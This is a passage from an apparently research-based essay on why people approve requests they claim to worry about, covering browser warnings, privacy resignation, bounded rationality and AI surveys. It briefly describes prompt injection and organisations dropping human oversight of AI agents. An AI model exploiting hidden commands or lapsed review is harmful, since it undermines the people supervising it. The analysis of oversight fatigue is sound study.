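The finding is striking partly because people who install a privacy tool presumably care about privacy. But Böhme and Köpsell inferred habituation from its apparent result, without observing it develop. A user might also have read the licence-style dialog carefully and accepted it, reasonably assuming that the software would not work otherwise, which would be closer to resignation than to inattention.

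### Browser warnings that most people heeded

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, tested whether repetition had made browser security warnings useless. They measured how often users clicked through to the website after seeing a warning, using more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed in ordinary use.

| Reason for the warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
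|---|---|---|
| Site contains malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site imitates another to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users turned back in five of the six cases. Earlier laboratory studies found far worse results, but many tested older designs, and some participants clicked through because they felt safe in a laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

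These figures refute the view that people ignore every warning. They are weaker evidence against habituation, because the warnings were rare. Chrome installations that displayed any malware warning averaged about three in just under five weeks. Nearly all of those warnings were also correct, whereas warnings about a website's identity are often false alarms caused by a badly configured security certificate. People seem to heed warnings that are rare and usually correct. Permission prompts, by contrast, are common, and most of the actions they cover are probably harmless.

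Responses to the identity warnings do show signs of habituation. The most common error in Chrome, a certificate from an issuer the browser did not trust, made up 56% of these warnings, and users clicked through it 82% of the time. Expired certificates made up 18%, and users clicked through those warnings 57% of the time. About half of the decisions to proceed past the more common error came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

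Akhawe and Felt say only that this behaviour is consistent with warning fatigue, and they are right to be cautious. Chrome repeated its warning on every visit to a site with an untrusted certificate, so a regular visitor may have known that the site was safe. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to proceed. Suppose someone turns back from one such site and proceeds to a second one nine times. Chrome would record nine click-throughs out of ten warnings, and Firefox one out of two, for the same behaviour. The researchers also could not follow most users long enough to see whether individuals became less careful.

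Requiring more clicks to dismiss a warning did not obviously help. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users dismissed theirs more often. Akhawe and Felt suspect that people make a single decision and then click as many times as they have to. Technical skill, which many users of programming agents have, did not seem to protect people either. Linux users, who are probably more technical than average, clicked through 35% of Firefox's password-theft warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users, although the pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings.

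### From careless users to careless organisations

Organisations can also grow lax. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalization of deviance" to describe an organisation that ignores its safety rules, suffers no harm, and comes to treat the lapse as normal. The usual example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in an essay, which *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes and endorses.

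Rehberger first points out that language models are unreliable. They don't always follow instructions, and an attacker can hijack them by hiding commands in the text they read, a technique called prompt injection. Companies still let the output of these models trigger actions with serious consequences. Most of those actions turn out well, and the companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. They then relax their guard or drop human oversight altogether because "it worked last time".

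If one request in a thousand is harmful and a team approves 500 without reading them, there is about a 61% chance that nothing bad happens. When nothing does, the team will probably take that as evidence that its habits are safe.

This resembles habituation but works differently. A habituated user stops noticing the request, whereas the managers in Rehberger's account may notice the risk, discuss it and wrongly conclude from past good luck that it is acceptable. Their mistake is closer to crying wolf. The lapse can also continue after the people who began it have left. If habituation were the only cause, a new employee who has seen no prompts should read them carefully. But in an organisation that has normalised the lapse, a colleague will soon tell her that nobody reads them.

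The two processes could still reinforce each other. Users stop reading the requests, nothing goes wrong for a while, and the organisation takes this as proof that reading them was unnecessary. Rehberger warns of this sequence but gives no measurements, so how often it happens at AI companies is unknown.

### How to recognise habituation

The habituation explanation leads to predictions that not all rival explanations share. The table shows what each of the five explanations implies about how carefully a programmer reviews an agent's requests after approving them for some weeks.

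| Explanation | During one long session | After several days off | When only the prompt's appearance changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Falls | Partly recovers | Rises, at least for a while |
| Earned trust | Falls only as good results accumulate | Stays about the same | Stays the same |
| True preference | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Resignation | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low |
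| Bounded rationality | Falls if she is tired or rushed | Recovers if she is rested or has more time | Stays the same, unless the new design is easier to read |

A decline in attention within a session is weak evidence of habituation on its own, because tiredness would also cause it. Recovery after a break counts against earned trust, since a programmer doesn't forget over a weekend that her agent has a good record, but it doesn't rule out tiredness. Recovery after a change in the request's appearance is the strongest evidence of the three. A red border gives her no new information about the agent, no extra time and no more power over it, so if she starts reading again, her earlier approvals probably didn't reflect a settled judgment that reading was pointless.

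Akhawe and Felt's data could not provide this test, but Vance and colleagues ran it on phone apps. To run it on an AI agent, researchers could randomly assign programmers to approval requests with a fixed or changing design, and occasionally include a request that any attentive person would refuse. They would need to count approvals of those requests separately, because a careful programmer will also approve nearly everything when the agent's requests are reasonable. The trial would also have to last for weeks, because people get used to changing designs too. By the end of Vance and colleagues' study, even the students whose warnings kept changing were letting through almost a quarter of the risky apps.

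## Resignation among people who still want control

According to the resignation account, people notice a request, dislike it and agree anyway because they believe refusing would change nothing. A new design can win back users' attention, but that is of little use to people who are resigned. Privacy researchers developed this account in response to marketers who argued that people hand over their data because they like what they get in return.

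### Why someone who cares might still comply

The privacy calculus weighs the benefit of disclosing, B, against the chance of harm times its severity, H, but it leaves out what happens if a person refuses. If other companies already hold her data, she runs some risk either way, and what matters is how much refusing would reduce it. Let p₁ be the chance of harm if she agrees and p₀ the chance if she refuses. On this reckoning, she should refuse only if

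(p₁ − p₀) × H > B.

Suppose a shopper would count identity theft as a $5,000 loss. Dozens of companies already have her details, so she puts her risk at 10% if she joins a shop's loyalty scheme and 9.9% if she doesn't. Refusing is then worth $5 to her, so she joins for a $20 discount. If refusing would cut the risk to 2%, it would be worth $400 and she would stay out, even though she dreads identity theft no more than before. When refusing achieves almost nothing, a very worried shopper behaves just like one who doesn't care, and we can infer almost nothing about her preferences from her behaviour.

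### How many people are resigned

For Turow, Hennessy and Draper's *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), a polling firm telephoned 1,506 American internet users. Interviewers asked whether they agreed with the statement "I want to have control over what marketers can learn about me online" and whether they had "come to accept" that they had little such control. The two statements appeared in random order among six, so that respondents would not connect them. The researchers classed anyone who agreed with both as resigned. *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise with 2,014 adults in 2022.

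| | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Want control over what marketers learn | 84% | 91% |
| Have little control over it | 65% | 79% |
| Strongly agree that they have little control | 31% | 26% |
| Agree with both statements (resigned) | 58% | 74% |
| Would trade grocery data for discounts | 43% | 47% |
| Resigned, among those who would make that trade | 57% | 81% |

Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data* presents the change from 58% to 74% as a large increase in resignation. Some of the increase may come from changes to the survey. In 2022 the second statement said "come to believe" instead of "come to accept", and people can believe they have little control without accepting it. Most respondents also answered online rather than by phone. The share who agreed strongly that they had little control fell, so all the growth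 came from milder agreement.

The second statement is also weaker than full resignation, which includes the belief that nothing one does will help. In 2022, only 46% agreed that it makes no difference whether they try to protect their data. Since 91% wanted control, between 37% and 46% must have held both views, which is a large share but well short of three quarters.

The bigger difficulty is that resignation may not explain what people do. The grocery question asked respondents to imagine that their usual supermarket offered discounts in exchange for recording all their purchases. In 2015, 57% of those who said yes were resigned, but so were 58% of the whole sample. The published percentages imply that about 42% of resigned people and 44% of the others would have accepted. Turow and colleagues report a correlation of −0.01 between resignation and accepting discounts. They still concluded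 that people who exchange data for benefits are more likely to do so while resigned than because they have weighed costs and benefits. Only 32% of those who accepted thought such trades were fair in general, but the correlation between thinking them fair and accepting was 0.56, which is good evidence that true preference explains some of the behaviour.

The lack of a correlation does not refute the resignation account, though, because the people who were not resigned included two different groups. Of every 100 respondents, 42 were not resigned. About 26 of them wanted control and did not agree that they lacked it, and the other 16 did not say they wanted control. Since the first group had the most reason to refuse the discount and the second had the least, suppose a quarter of the first and three quarters of the second accepted it. The acceptance rate among people who were not resigned would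 then be 44%, almost the same as among the resigned. A fair test would compare resigned people only with others who want control and think they have some.

The 2022 figures seem to fit the account better. By the same arithmetic, about 51% of resigned people would have taken the deal, compared with 34% of the others. The reason for the change is unclear, and both surveys used an imaginary offer.

### Whether companies encourage resignation

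Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, argue that resignation is a rational response to surveillance and that routine corporate practices encourage it. They name four: placation, which soothes worries without removing their cause; diversion, which draws attention away from the contested practice; jargon, which makes that practice hard to understand; and misnaming, which gives it a misleading label.

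The term "privacy policy" is the best-documented example of misnaming. Many people think a website with a privacy policy will not share their data without permission, but the policy may say that the site does share it. *Persistent Misperceptions* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2018) traced this misunderstanding from 2003 to 2015. In the 2022 survey, 56% still answered wrongly or did not know. Turow told the ACLU of Florida that marketers know about the confusion and benefit from it. He would replace the label with "How We Use Your Data".

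Companies may also make a show of complying with privacy rules while continuing to extract data, according to research described in *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car* (2026). In one tactic, called "party-hopping", a company converts third-party data into first-party data, so a customer's decision to reject third-party tracking may have little effect.

Someone who believes that a privacy policy guarantees privacy is reassured, which is nearly the opposite of resigned. In the 2015 survey, people who knew more about marketers' practices were more likely to be resigned. Uninformed people may therefore comply because misleading labels make them feel safe, while informed people comply because they feel helpless. Draper and Turow's argument depends on the informed group, whose compliance misleading labels do least to explain.

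Companies benefit from this helplessness, but that doesn't prove they cause it. Even completely honest firms could leave people feeling overwhelmed if there were enough of them. Grover, Widera and Ananny (2025), in *Data disaffection*, offer a broader account in which institutions and shared feelings, as well as individual reactions, lead people to accept data collection as inevitable. To isolate the effect of corporate practices, researchers would have to compare people who use clear services with similar people who use confusing ones.

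### Cynicism and fatigue

Privacy researchers also study cynicism, which overlaps with resignation. Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini (2016), in *Privacy cynicism*, proposed that some users faced with seemingly overwhelming threats become cynical and neglect to protect themselves. They saw cynicism as a way of coping that lets people keep using services that worry them. Lutz and Hoffmann, in a later chapter also called *Privacy cynicism*, divide the attitude into mistrust, powerlessness, uncertainty and resignation. A person can be resigned without being cynical, for example if she trusts her bank completely but still expects criminals to steal its records.

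These dimensions may affect behaviour differently. Mistrust might prompt someone to use a false name, while resignation would make her wonder why she should bother. *Data capitalism and the user* (Lutz, Hoffmann and Ranzini) examines cynicism among Germans who, according to Grant's (2021) summary, did not find protecting their privacy entirely futile. A high score for cynicism therefore doesn't mean that someone has given up.

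Privacy fatigue is weariness with having to think about privacy. In *The role of privacy fatigue in online privacy behavior*, Choi, Park and Jung measured it with questions about emotional exhaustion and cynicism, based on research on burnout. They surveyed 324 internet users and found that fatigue had a stronger effect on privacy behaviour than concern did. This is more direct evidence of a link with behaviour than the 2015 resignation survey provides. But it comes from a single survey, and people who do little to protect their privacy may say they are exhausted to explain their inaction. Because the measure also includes cynicism, the result can't be attributed to exhaustion alone.

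People can develop privacy fatigue without answering many requests. *Online Privacy Fatigue*, a review of this research, mentions constant news of data breaches as a possible cause. Fewer permission prompts should therefore help with approval fatigue, but would do little for people worn down by the news and nothing for those who think their answers don't matter.

### AI that people feel they cannot avoid

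Some people who feel unable to refuse AI are right, including many of the 31% of employed adults who told the Rutgers researchers that their job requires it. They can't decline it as easily as a shopper can decline a supermarket discount. In *An organisational cultivation of digital resignation*, Bagger (2021) studied an earlier version of this problem among employees whose companies had adopted Workplace, Facebook's social network for businesses. The employer chose the platform, and the staff had to work out what it meant for their privacy and time off.

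Companies also add AI to products that people already use. In 2025 Google said that users could not turn off AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. People who wanted to avoid the summaries could switch to a view that showed only links, but they had to run the search first and switch again for each new search.

*Majority of Americans tired of hearing about AI despite widespread use* (Idaho Business Review, 2026) reports a Talker Research survey of 2,000 adults in which 46% called AI "nearly impossible to escape" in their daily lives. An enthusiast could say the same, so this doesn't measure resignation. Pew came closer in June 2025 by asking people both whether they wanted more control over AI in their lives (61% did) and whether they had much (57% said little or none). The share who held both views could be anywhere from 18% to 57%, and nobody can say how widespread resignation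 about AI is until pollsters publish that figure.

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues published interviews with 19 users of chatbots such as ChatGPT. The paper's title quotes the phrase "fair game" to describe exchanging personal data for help, which suggests a bargain more than resignation. However, users misunderstood what could happen to their data, so they may have misjudged the bargain.

Later studies found that some users were aware of the privacy risks of chatbots and others had not thought about them. The 300 respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) did not, on average, believe that their conversations with chatbots would stay private. They rated their concern at 64 on a scale where 50 was neutral. A participant in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) had "never really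 thought" about how much data went into chatbots until the researchers supplied a tool for removing it. Seven participants said that the study had made them think more about privacy or become more cautious. People who had never considered refusing were not resigned, even if they behaved as if they were.

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Neglect to Resignation*, show how the attitude can develop. They interviewed 31 Chinese smartphone users in 2014 and again in 2017, 2020 and 2023, by which time 25 remained. At first, participants gave apps access to their contacts or location because the apps seemed to need it. When advertisements began to match their searches, they grew watchful, and some separated their accounts or fed apps misleading information. They later realised that AI could combine ordinary data, such as their voice and movements, into a profile of them. Protecting their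 information one app at a time no longer seemed to accomplish much, and many became resigned.

Attention rose in the middle stage, whereas habituation would predict that it falls with repetition. The sample was small, though, and the researchers recruited some participants through their own contacts. They also stayed in touch with participants between interviews and told them how their earlier answers were informing the study. Nine years of conversations about privacy may have made these people more watchful than other smartphone users.

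### Telling resignation from indifference and convenience

The clearest way to tell resigned people from indifferent ones is to offer them a refusal that works, which lowers p₀ in the formula. Resigned people should then start refusing, while indifferent people should carry on as before, because H is small for them whatever the odds. *Privy* (2026) reports that participants who had struggled to exercise their privacy rights often managed the same tasks with targeted support. This shows that practical obstacles can stop people, but because the researchers set the tasks, it doesn't show how many would have attempted them unprompted.

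People who can't protect their data themselves may still want the government to do it. In the 2022 survey, 79% said it was urgent for Congress to regulate companies' use of personal information. Even with the smallest possible overlap between this group and the resigned respondents, at least seven in ten resigned people must have agreed. Only 18% of all respondents said they didn't care what companies learned about them. Indifference can't explain those answers, but respondents didn't have to give anything up to support regulation in a survey.

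A sceptic could still reply that people call themselves resigned to excuse choosing convenience. One 74-year-old woman interviewed for *Towards democratic data agency* (2025) had tried strict privacy settings and "found out that I could not use some of the functions I enjoy". The settings worked, but she seems to have given them up to get those functions back. Hoffmann and colleagues' idea of cynicism as a coping mechanism also fits the sceptic's view, because people have a motive to hold a belief that eases discomfort.

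The supermarket question gives the sceptic more support. Refusing was easy and would have kept that particular data from the store. About 58% of resigned people in 2015 and 49% in 2022 did not accept the offer, so many could evidently say no when they wanted to. In 2015, acceptance in the whole sample also fell from 43% to 19% when interviewers said the store would use the purchases to guess a shopper's racial or ethnic background. If those who changed their minds had first agreed because they thought refusal was futile, hearing this should not have made so much difference. Many had probably not thought about what the store would learn from their purchases.

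People who know more about data collection are more often resigned, which is harder to explain if resignation is only an excuse, since an excuse doesn't require expertise. The belief that one has no choice can also be both convenient and true, as it is for an employee whose manager has told her to use AI. One way to distinguish real resignation from an excuse would be to ask people whether they would support a ban on trading data for discounts, even if they lost their own discounts. Someone who had only been making excuses would probably want to keep the discount.

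Resignation is a weaker explanation of why people approve AI agents' requests. A programmer who refuses a permission prompt stops the command from running, so she can't reasonably think that refusing achieves nothing. Resignation could explain why she uses the agent at all, especially if her employer requires it. It could also affect her approvals if her deadlines are based on the agent's speed. She may then expect that refusing a command will only make her late, and that she will eventually have to approve a similar one.

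## Bounded rationality and the cost of exercising control

A programmer can want control over her AI agent, notice every permission prompt, know that refusing would stop the command, and still approve nearly everything because she has no time to think each request through. On the bounded-rationality account, deciding well takes effort, and she faces more decisions than she can consider carefully.

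### Simon's alternative to "economic man"

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon criticised the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows all his options, knows what each would lead to, and works out which is best. Simon saw no evidence that people make these calculations in situations of any complexity. He suggested that they often consider only some of their options instead, sort the outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and take the first option that is good enough. Someone selling a house, for example, can't compare every buyer who might turn up. She sets a price she would accept, takes an offer above it when one comes, and adjusts the price if the offers surprise her.

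Chess shows how much work this can save. Simon estimated that the next 16 moves from a mid-game position could unfold in about 10²⁴ ways. A player who looked only for a clearly good line could manage by examining fewer than 100 of them. She might miss a better move, but she could never finish examining every line.

A shortcut can be the most sensible way to decide, so Simon's phrase "bounded rationality" doesn't imply stupidity. A programmer who approves any command that looks routine will nearly always be right, but she will also approve the rare harmful command that looks routine.

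### The cost of reading

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated how long it would take Americans to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. The typical policy among the 75 most popular websites ran to about 2,500 words, or ten minutes' reading, and the average American internet user visited an estimated 1,462 different sites a year. Reading each site's policy once would therefore take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, which doesn't match its own calculation.) McDonald and Cranor valued the nation's reading time at $781 billion a year, compared with about $21 billion for the entire American online advertising market.

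The number of sites is the weakest part of the estimate, because McDonald and Cranor had to extrapolate it from weekly and monthly figures. But if people visited only half as many sites, they would still need 122 hours. Skimming doesn't help much. The researchers asked 212 people to look up facts in a policy, and finding the company's street address took about six minutes. Answering five questions about privacy took a typical participant 18 to 26 minutes, longer than reading the average policy in full at normal speed.

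People who don't read privacy policies may still care about privacy. McDonald and Cranor estimate that reading them all would take each person about $3,500 worth of time a year, so even someone who valued her privacy at $3,000 a year would do better to skip most of them. Permission prompts are far shorter, but they come more often, and understanding a command can take much longer than reading it. A single line may delete a folder, and the programmer can't tell whether that matters until she remembers what was in it.

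### When a prompt is worth checking

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, proposed a simple test for security advice, which is that following it should cost people less than the harm it prevents on average. The same test works for permission prompts. Let c be the time it takes to check a prompt, p the chance that the action is harmful, and L the time lost if a harmful action goes through. Checking is worthwhile if

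c < p × L.

Suppose that checking an action takes 10 seconds, that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and that repairing the damage from a harmful action takes five hours, or 18,000 seconds. The expected repair time per unchecked action, p × L, is then 18 seconds, which is longer than the check. Over 1,000 prompts, a programmer who skips every check can expect to lose 18,000 seconds to repairs, over two hours more than the 10,000 seconds that checking would have taken.

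She may skip them anyway because of present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. *Privacy in Electronic Commerce and the Economics of Immediate Gratification* (Acquisti, 2004) uses a standard economic model of present bias, in which people multiply all later gains and losses by a number β between 0 and 1. Checking takes the programmer's time now, while the damage from a harmful action comes later, so she compares c with β × p × L. If β is 0.5, the 18 seconds feel like 9. That is less than the 10 seconds checking would take, so she approves without looking.

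The same model explains why she might tell a pollster that she wants to check. If the pollster asks how closely she intends to supervise her agent next month, the effort and the harm both lie in the future, so she discounts both. She compares 5 seconds of effort with 9 seconds of harm and sincerely says that she will check every command. When the prompt appears, the effort is immediate and she no longer discounts it. She now compares 10 seconds with 9 and skips the check. She exercises less control than she said she wanted, even though her view of the risks has not changed.

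The model shows only that present bias could produce the gap. Acquisti made up the numbers in his examples and called for experiments to test the theory. In Cofone's voucher experiment, few people paid to commit to privacy early, although people who know they are present-biased should want to. Present bias also matters only if the harm comes noticeably later than the effort. It could explain why a programmer overlooks a security hole that nobody will find for months, but it is a less convincing explanation when a bad command would break her program within a minute.

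So far we have assumed that checking always catches the harm. If the programmer catches only a share d of harmful actions, checking is worth d × p × L. With the same figures, she would need to catch at least 56% of them to justify the effort. The table shows the combined effect of her catch rate and present bias.

| Programmer | What checking feels worth | What she does | Is she making a mistake? |
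|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias, catches everything | 18 seconds | Checks | No |
| β = 0.5, catches everything | 9 seconds | Skips | Yes, she loses 8 seconds a prompt on average |
| No present bias, catches half | 9 seconds | Skips | No, she saves 1 second a prompt on average |
| β = 0.5, catches half | 4.5 seconds | Skips | No |

Three of these programmers approve everything without reading it, but only one is making a mistake. Identifying her from a log of approvals requires separate evidence of how often users detect harmful actions when they check.

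### What people learn from rare events

The programmer in these examples knows that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. A real programmer has to judge the risk largely from her own experience, which can make rare dangers seem smaller than they are.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students in Israel to choose between gambles for real money. Half read a description of the odds. The rest saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each one as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before choosing. In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 points and a 1-in-10 chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had clicked. In all six problems, the two groups' choices differed in the direction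 we would expect if the students who clicked gave rare events too little weight, although in one problem the difference could have been chance.

Part of the reason is that people stopped sampling early. The median student clicked 15 times per problem, and 78% saw the rare event less often than its true odds implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected chose to risk it, compared with 6 of the other 13. The students also seemed to give more weight to their most recent samples, which were unlikely to include a rare event. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half only 59%.

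Researchers disagree about how much of the tendency to underweight rare events is a psychological bias. Barron and Ursino (2013) explain in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that Fox and Hadar attributed the effect to sampling error, since people who have rarely or never seen an event have little reason to take it into account. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error is not the full explanation. If it were, telling users the true rate of harmful actions should correct the problem. But if people also underweight risks they have seen for themselves, they may pay too little attention even to a rate they know.

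Sampling error alone could mislead most users of an AI agent. If each action has an independent chance p of being harmful, the chance of seeing no harmful action in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 1,000 and n at 100, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰, so about 90% of users would see no harmful action in their first 100 prompts.

A hundred harmless prompts also barely help a programmer tell whether the rate of harmful prompts is 1 in 10,000 or the higher rate in the example above. At the lower rate, about 99% of users would see no harmful prompts in a hundred. Checking is worthwhile at the higher rate but not at the lower one, where it would save less than 2 seconds a prompt.

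The risk also accumulates over many prompts, which is hard to appreciate when considering them one at a time. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per prompt, the chance of at least one harmful action in 1,000 prompts is about 63%. Acquisti compares risks of this kind to smoking, citing research in which young smokers understood the long-term danger but not how much each extra cigarette added to it.

### Why people stay with the default

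A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Simon's theory suggests one reason people keep defaults. If they examine options one at a time and stop at the first that is good enough, the order in which they see the options can decide the outcome. The seller of a house has to consider offers in the order they arrive, and a software designer can similarly put one setting ahead of the others. A programmer who would be content either to approve commands herself or to let a second AI model review them will probably keep whichever arrangement is in place when she installs the agent. The MIT students who chose different digital wallets depending on the order of the list may also have settled on the first acceptable option.

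If this theory is right, defaults will most strongly influence people who find several options acceptable, and people who find the default unacceptable will keep looking.

Present bias can keep people with a default even when they want to change it. Suppose a programmer could spend 10 minutes restricting her agent to a single folder, which would save her an average of one minute a day in repairs. If she gives future time half the weight of time today (β = 0.5), doing it today feels like 10 minutes of work, while doing it tomorrow feels like 5.5, half of 11 minutes (10 for the work and one for another day's repairs). She decides to do it tomorrow, but the next day she faces the same comparison and puts it off again. After a year she has lost about six hours to repairs, although each day she would rather have changed the setting that day than never.

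Acquisti shows that this can happen even as the danger grows. In one of his examples, the cost of protection rises from 5 to 6 to 8, while the expected damage from going without it rises from 7 to 9 to 15. Someone with a β of 0.5 who doesn't realise she procrastinates will put off protecting herself every time.

Measuring how strongly defaults influence people takes field experiments. But if either mechanism is operating, a user who has left a setting unchanged may never have decided that she wanted it.

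### How to tell bounded rationality from habituation and resignation

A programmer who habituates to prompts reads the first ones carefully and later ones less carefully. If the problem is instead the time checking takes, she will make mistakes from the first prompt, because checking takes at least as long on her first day as on her hundredth. Vance and colleagues' phone experiment may show both effects. The students let through 13% of the risky apps at the start and became less careful later. Repetition during the experiment can't explain the early mistakes, although the students may already have been used to similar warnings on their own phones.

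People may also conclude from a run of harmless prompts that the risk is small, which can cause a decline over time. Changing how the prompt looks would not reverse that kind of decline.

Resigned people respond differently from present-biased people when a choice becomes easier. Suppose the agent starts explaining each command in plain language, which cuts the time to check it from 10 seconds to 4. The present-biased programmer now compares 4 seconds with 9 and starts checking. A resigned programmer, who believes that refusing is pointless, will not check however clear the explanation is.

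If programmers start checking commands when checking becomes easier, that is weaker evidence that they didn't truly prefer to skip it. A programmer who has carefully concluded that checking is worth only 5 seconds will also start once it takes 4. A better test would be to ask both programmers on Monday whether they want the agent to make them review every command on Friday, with each review still taking 10 seconds. The present-biased programmer should agree, because on Monday she discounts Friday's effort as well as the harm from skipping review. The other should say no on either day.

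### Could ignoring prompts be the best use of limited time?

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that people who ignore warnings are usually right to do so. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours, even a perfect defence saves the average user less than one second a day. He estimated that the average user lost about 2.2 minutes a year clearing up after phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. Spending a minute a day checking web addresses would take 365 minutes a year, over 160 times as long. He says experts tend to compare the effort with the worst that could happen, while users care about what usually happens.

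Herley also treats users' widespread rejection of security advice as evidence that following it isn't worth the effort. This is as circular as inferring that disclosure benefits people because they choose to disclose. His separate estimates of time and losses are much better evidence.

For AI agents, the same calculation can favor checking. A programmer who receives 100 prompts a day would spend nearly 17 minutes checking them, but would lose an average of 30 minutes a day by ignoring them, given the risk and repair time assumed earlier. If only 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, ignoring them would lose her an average of 3 minutes a day, and Herley's conclusion would hold for her too.

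The theory of rational inattention takes the objection further. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, describe people as choosing how much to find out before they act. In the standard version, they maximise

expected payoff − λ × I,

where I is the amount of information they process, measured by how much it reduces their uncertainty, and λ is the cost of each unit. If someone is already confident enough about the answer, the best amount of information is none. An employer who is nearly sure that an applicant will be good, for example, should hire her without reading her CV. A programmer who is nearly sure that a command is safe should likewise approve it unread.

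On this view, approving everything can be the best policy even for an unbiased person who cares about control. Acquisti and Grossklags (2005) similarly warn that evidence of bias in people's privacy decisions doesn't necessarily mean they are acting against their own interests.

Simon's paper contains a reply to this argument. To choose the best amount of attention, people would need to know what it would take to find out more and what they would gain, and he thought they generally don't. Maćkowiak and colleagues answer that people needn't work this out each time, because they can learn a good strategy through repetition and then apply it with little effort, as drivers do when they look for traffic signs. The theory therefore fits repeated decisions best.

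Programmers answer permission prompts repeatedly, but when harm is rare, repetition teaches them little about whether they need to check. A driver soon finds out if she has been looking in the wrong place for signs, while most programmers will see nothing go wrong in their first 100 prompts whether or not they should be checking. Maćkowiak and colleagues also point out that mistaken beliefs can be especially damaging in their model, because such beliefs affect what people pay attention to as well as how they act. A programmer who wrongly believes that her agent is almost perfectly safe will stop looking for evidence that it isn't.

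Even if ignoring prompts is in the programmer's interest, it may not be in other people's. Herley notes that banks refund most losses from online fraud, so their customers have little reason to take precautions. Similarly, suppose a harmful command creates five hours of work, two for the programmer and three for her clients. Checking each command then saves her about 7 seconds of work on average, and saves everyone together 18. If checking takes 10 seconds, she can rationally approve without looking, even though her clients would want her to check.

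## Whether concern predicts who uses AI and what they delegate

Habituation, resignation and lack of time could all explain why people fail to act on their concerns about AI. But perhaps most people do act on them. If those who worry most about AI also use it least and delegate least to it, there is little inaction to explain. Several surveys now record attitudes and use for the same respondents, so we can measure the overlap directly instead of inferring it from national totals. Most ask about privacy, accuracy or jobs, and few ask about losing control.

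### Worried people use AI less, but the most worried groups don't

People who use AI more usually worry about it less. In a global survey for Google, 71% of people who didn't use AI were more concerned than excited, compared with 31% of users and 14% of heavy users. Google has an interest in that result, but the Annenberg survey also found that non-users were nearly twice as likely as heavy users to expect AI to harm the country.

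Gallup and Microsoft found a similar pattern in 37 countries, with daily users more likely than others to trust AI to provide accurate information (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that the biggest unanswered question was whether using AI makes people trust it or people who already trust it are more willing to use it. He also pointed out that Gallup measured only trust in AI's accuracy. Someone can trust a chatbot's facts and still not want an agent to send emails for her.

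Comparisons between groups show a different pattern. Several wealthy Western countries, including the Netherlands, Canada and the UK, rank near the top for worry, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Age groups in the United States show a similar paradox. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026) reports that most adults under 30 use chatbots, yet they are the most sceptical age group about AI's future. In this Pew survey, 48% of under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. In polling by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

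These two patterns are compatible, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there are 100 young people and 100 older people.

| | Expect harm from AI | Use AI, among those expecting harm | Use AI, among the rest | Use AI overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 50 | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| Older people | 40 | 15% | 35% | 27% |

In both age groups, people who expect harm are 20 percentage points less likely to use AI. Young people expect more harm than older people but still use AI far more, because they have other reasons to use it, such as coursework. When all 200 people are pooled, the gap therefore shrinks to about 16 points. Young people's greater use of AI doesn't prove that concern has no effect on them.

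Women are also more concerned about AI than men. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* reports that 33% of women and 27% of men expect AI to affect them badly over the next 20 years, while 17% of women and 29% of men expect it to affect them well. Yet women have almost caught up in using chatbots. EMARKETER's *GenAI use reaches parity across genders as daily habits diverge* cites Pew figures showing that, from 2024 to 2026, use rose by 19 points to 47% among women and by 11 points to 50% among men. Pew's change of question may explain part of women's larger increase if more women than men had heard nothing about chatbots in 2024. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that more men than women still use chatbots every day. Concern may therefore limit how often people use AI more than whether they try it.

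### The reasons people give for staying away

In a Pew survey, 54% of Americans who don't use chatbots, or more than a quarter of all US adults, said worry about their personal information was a major reason for not using them. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and 5% thought it was extremely or very likely.

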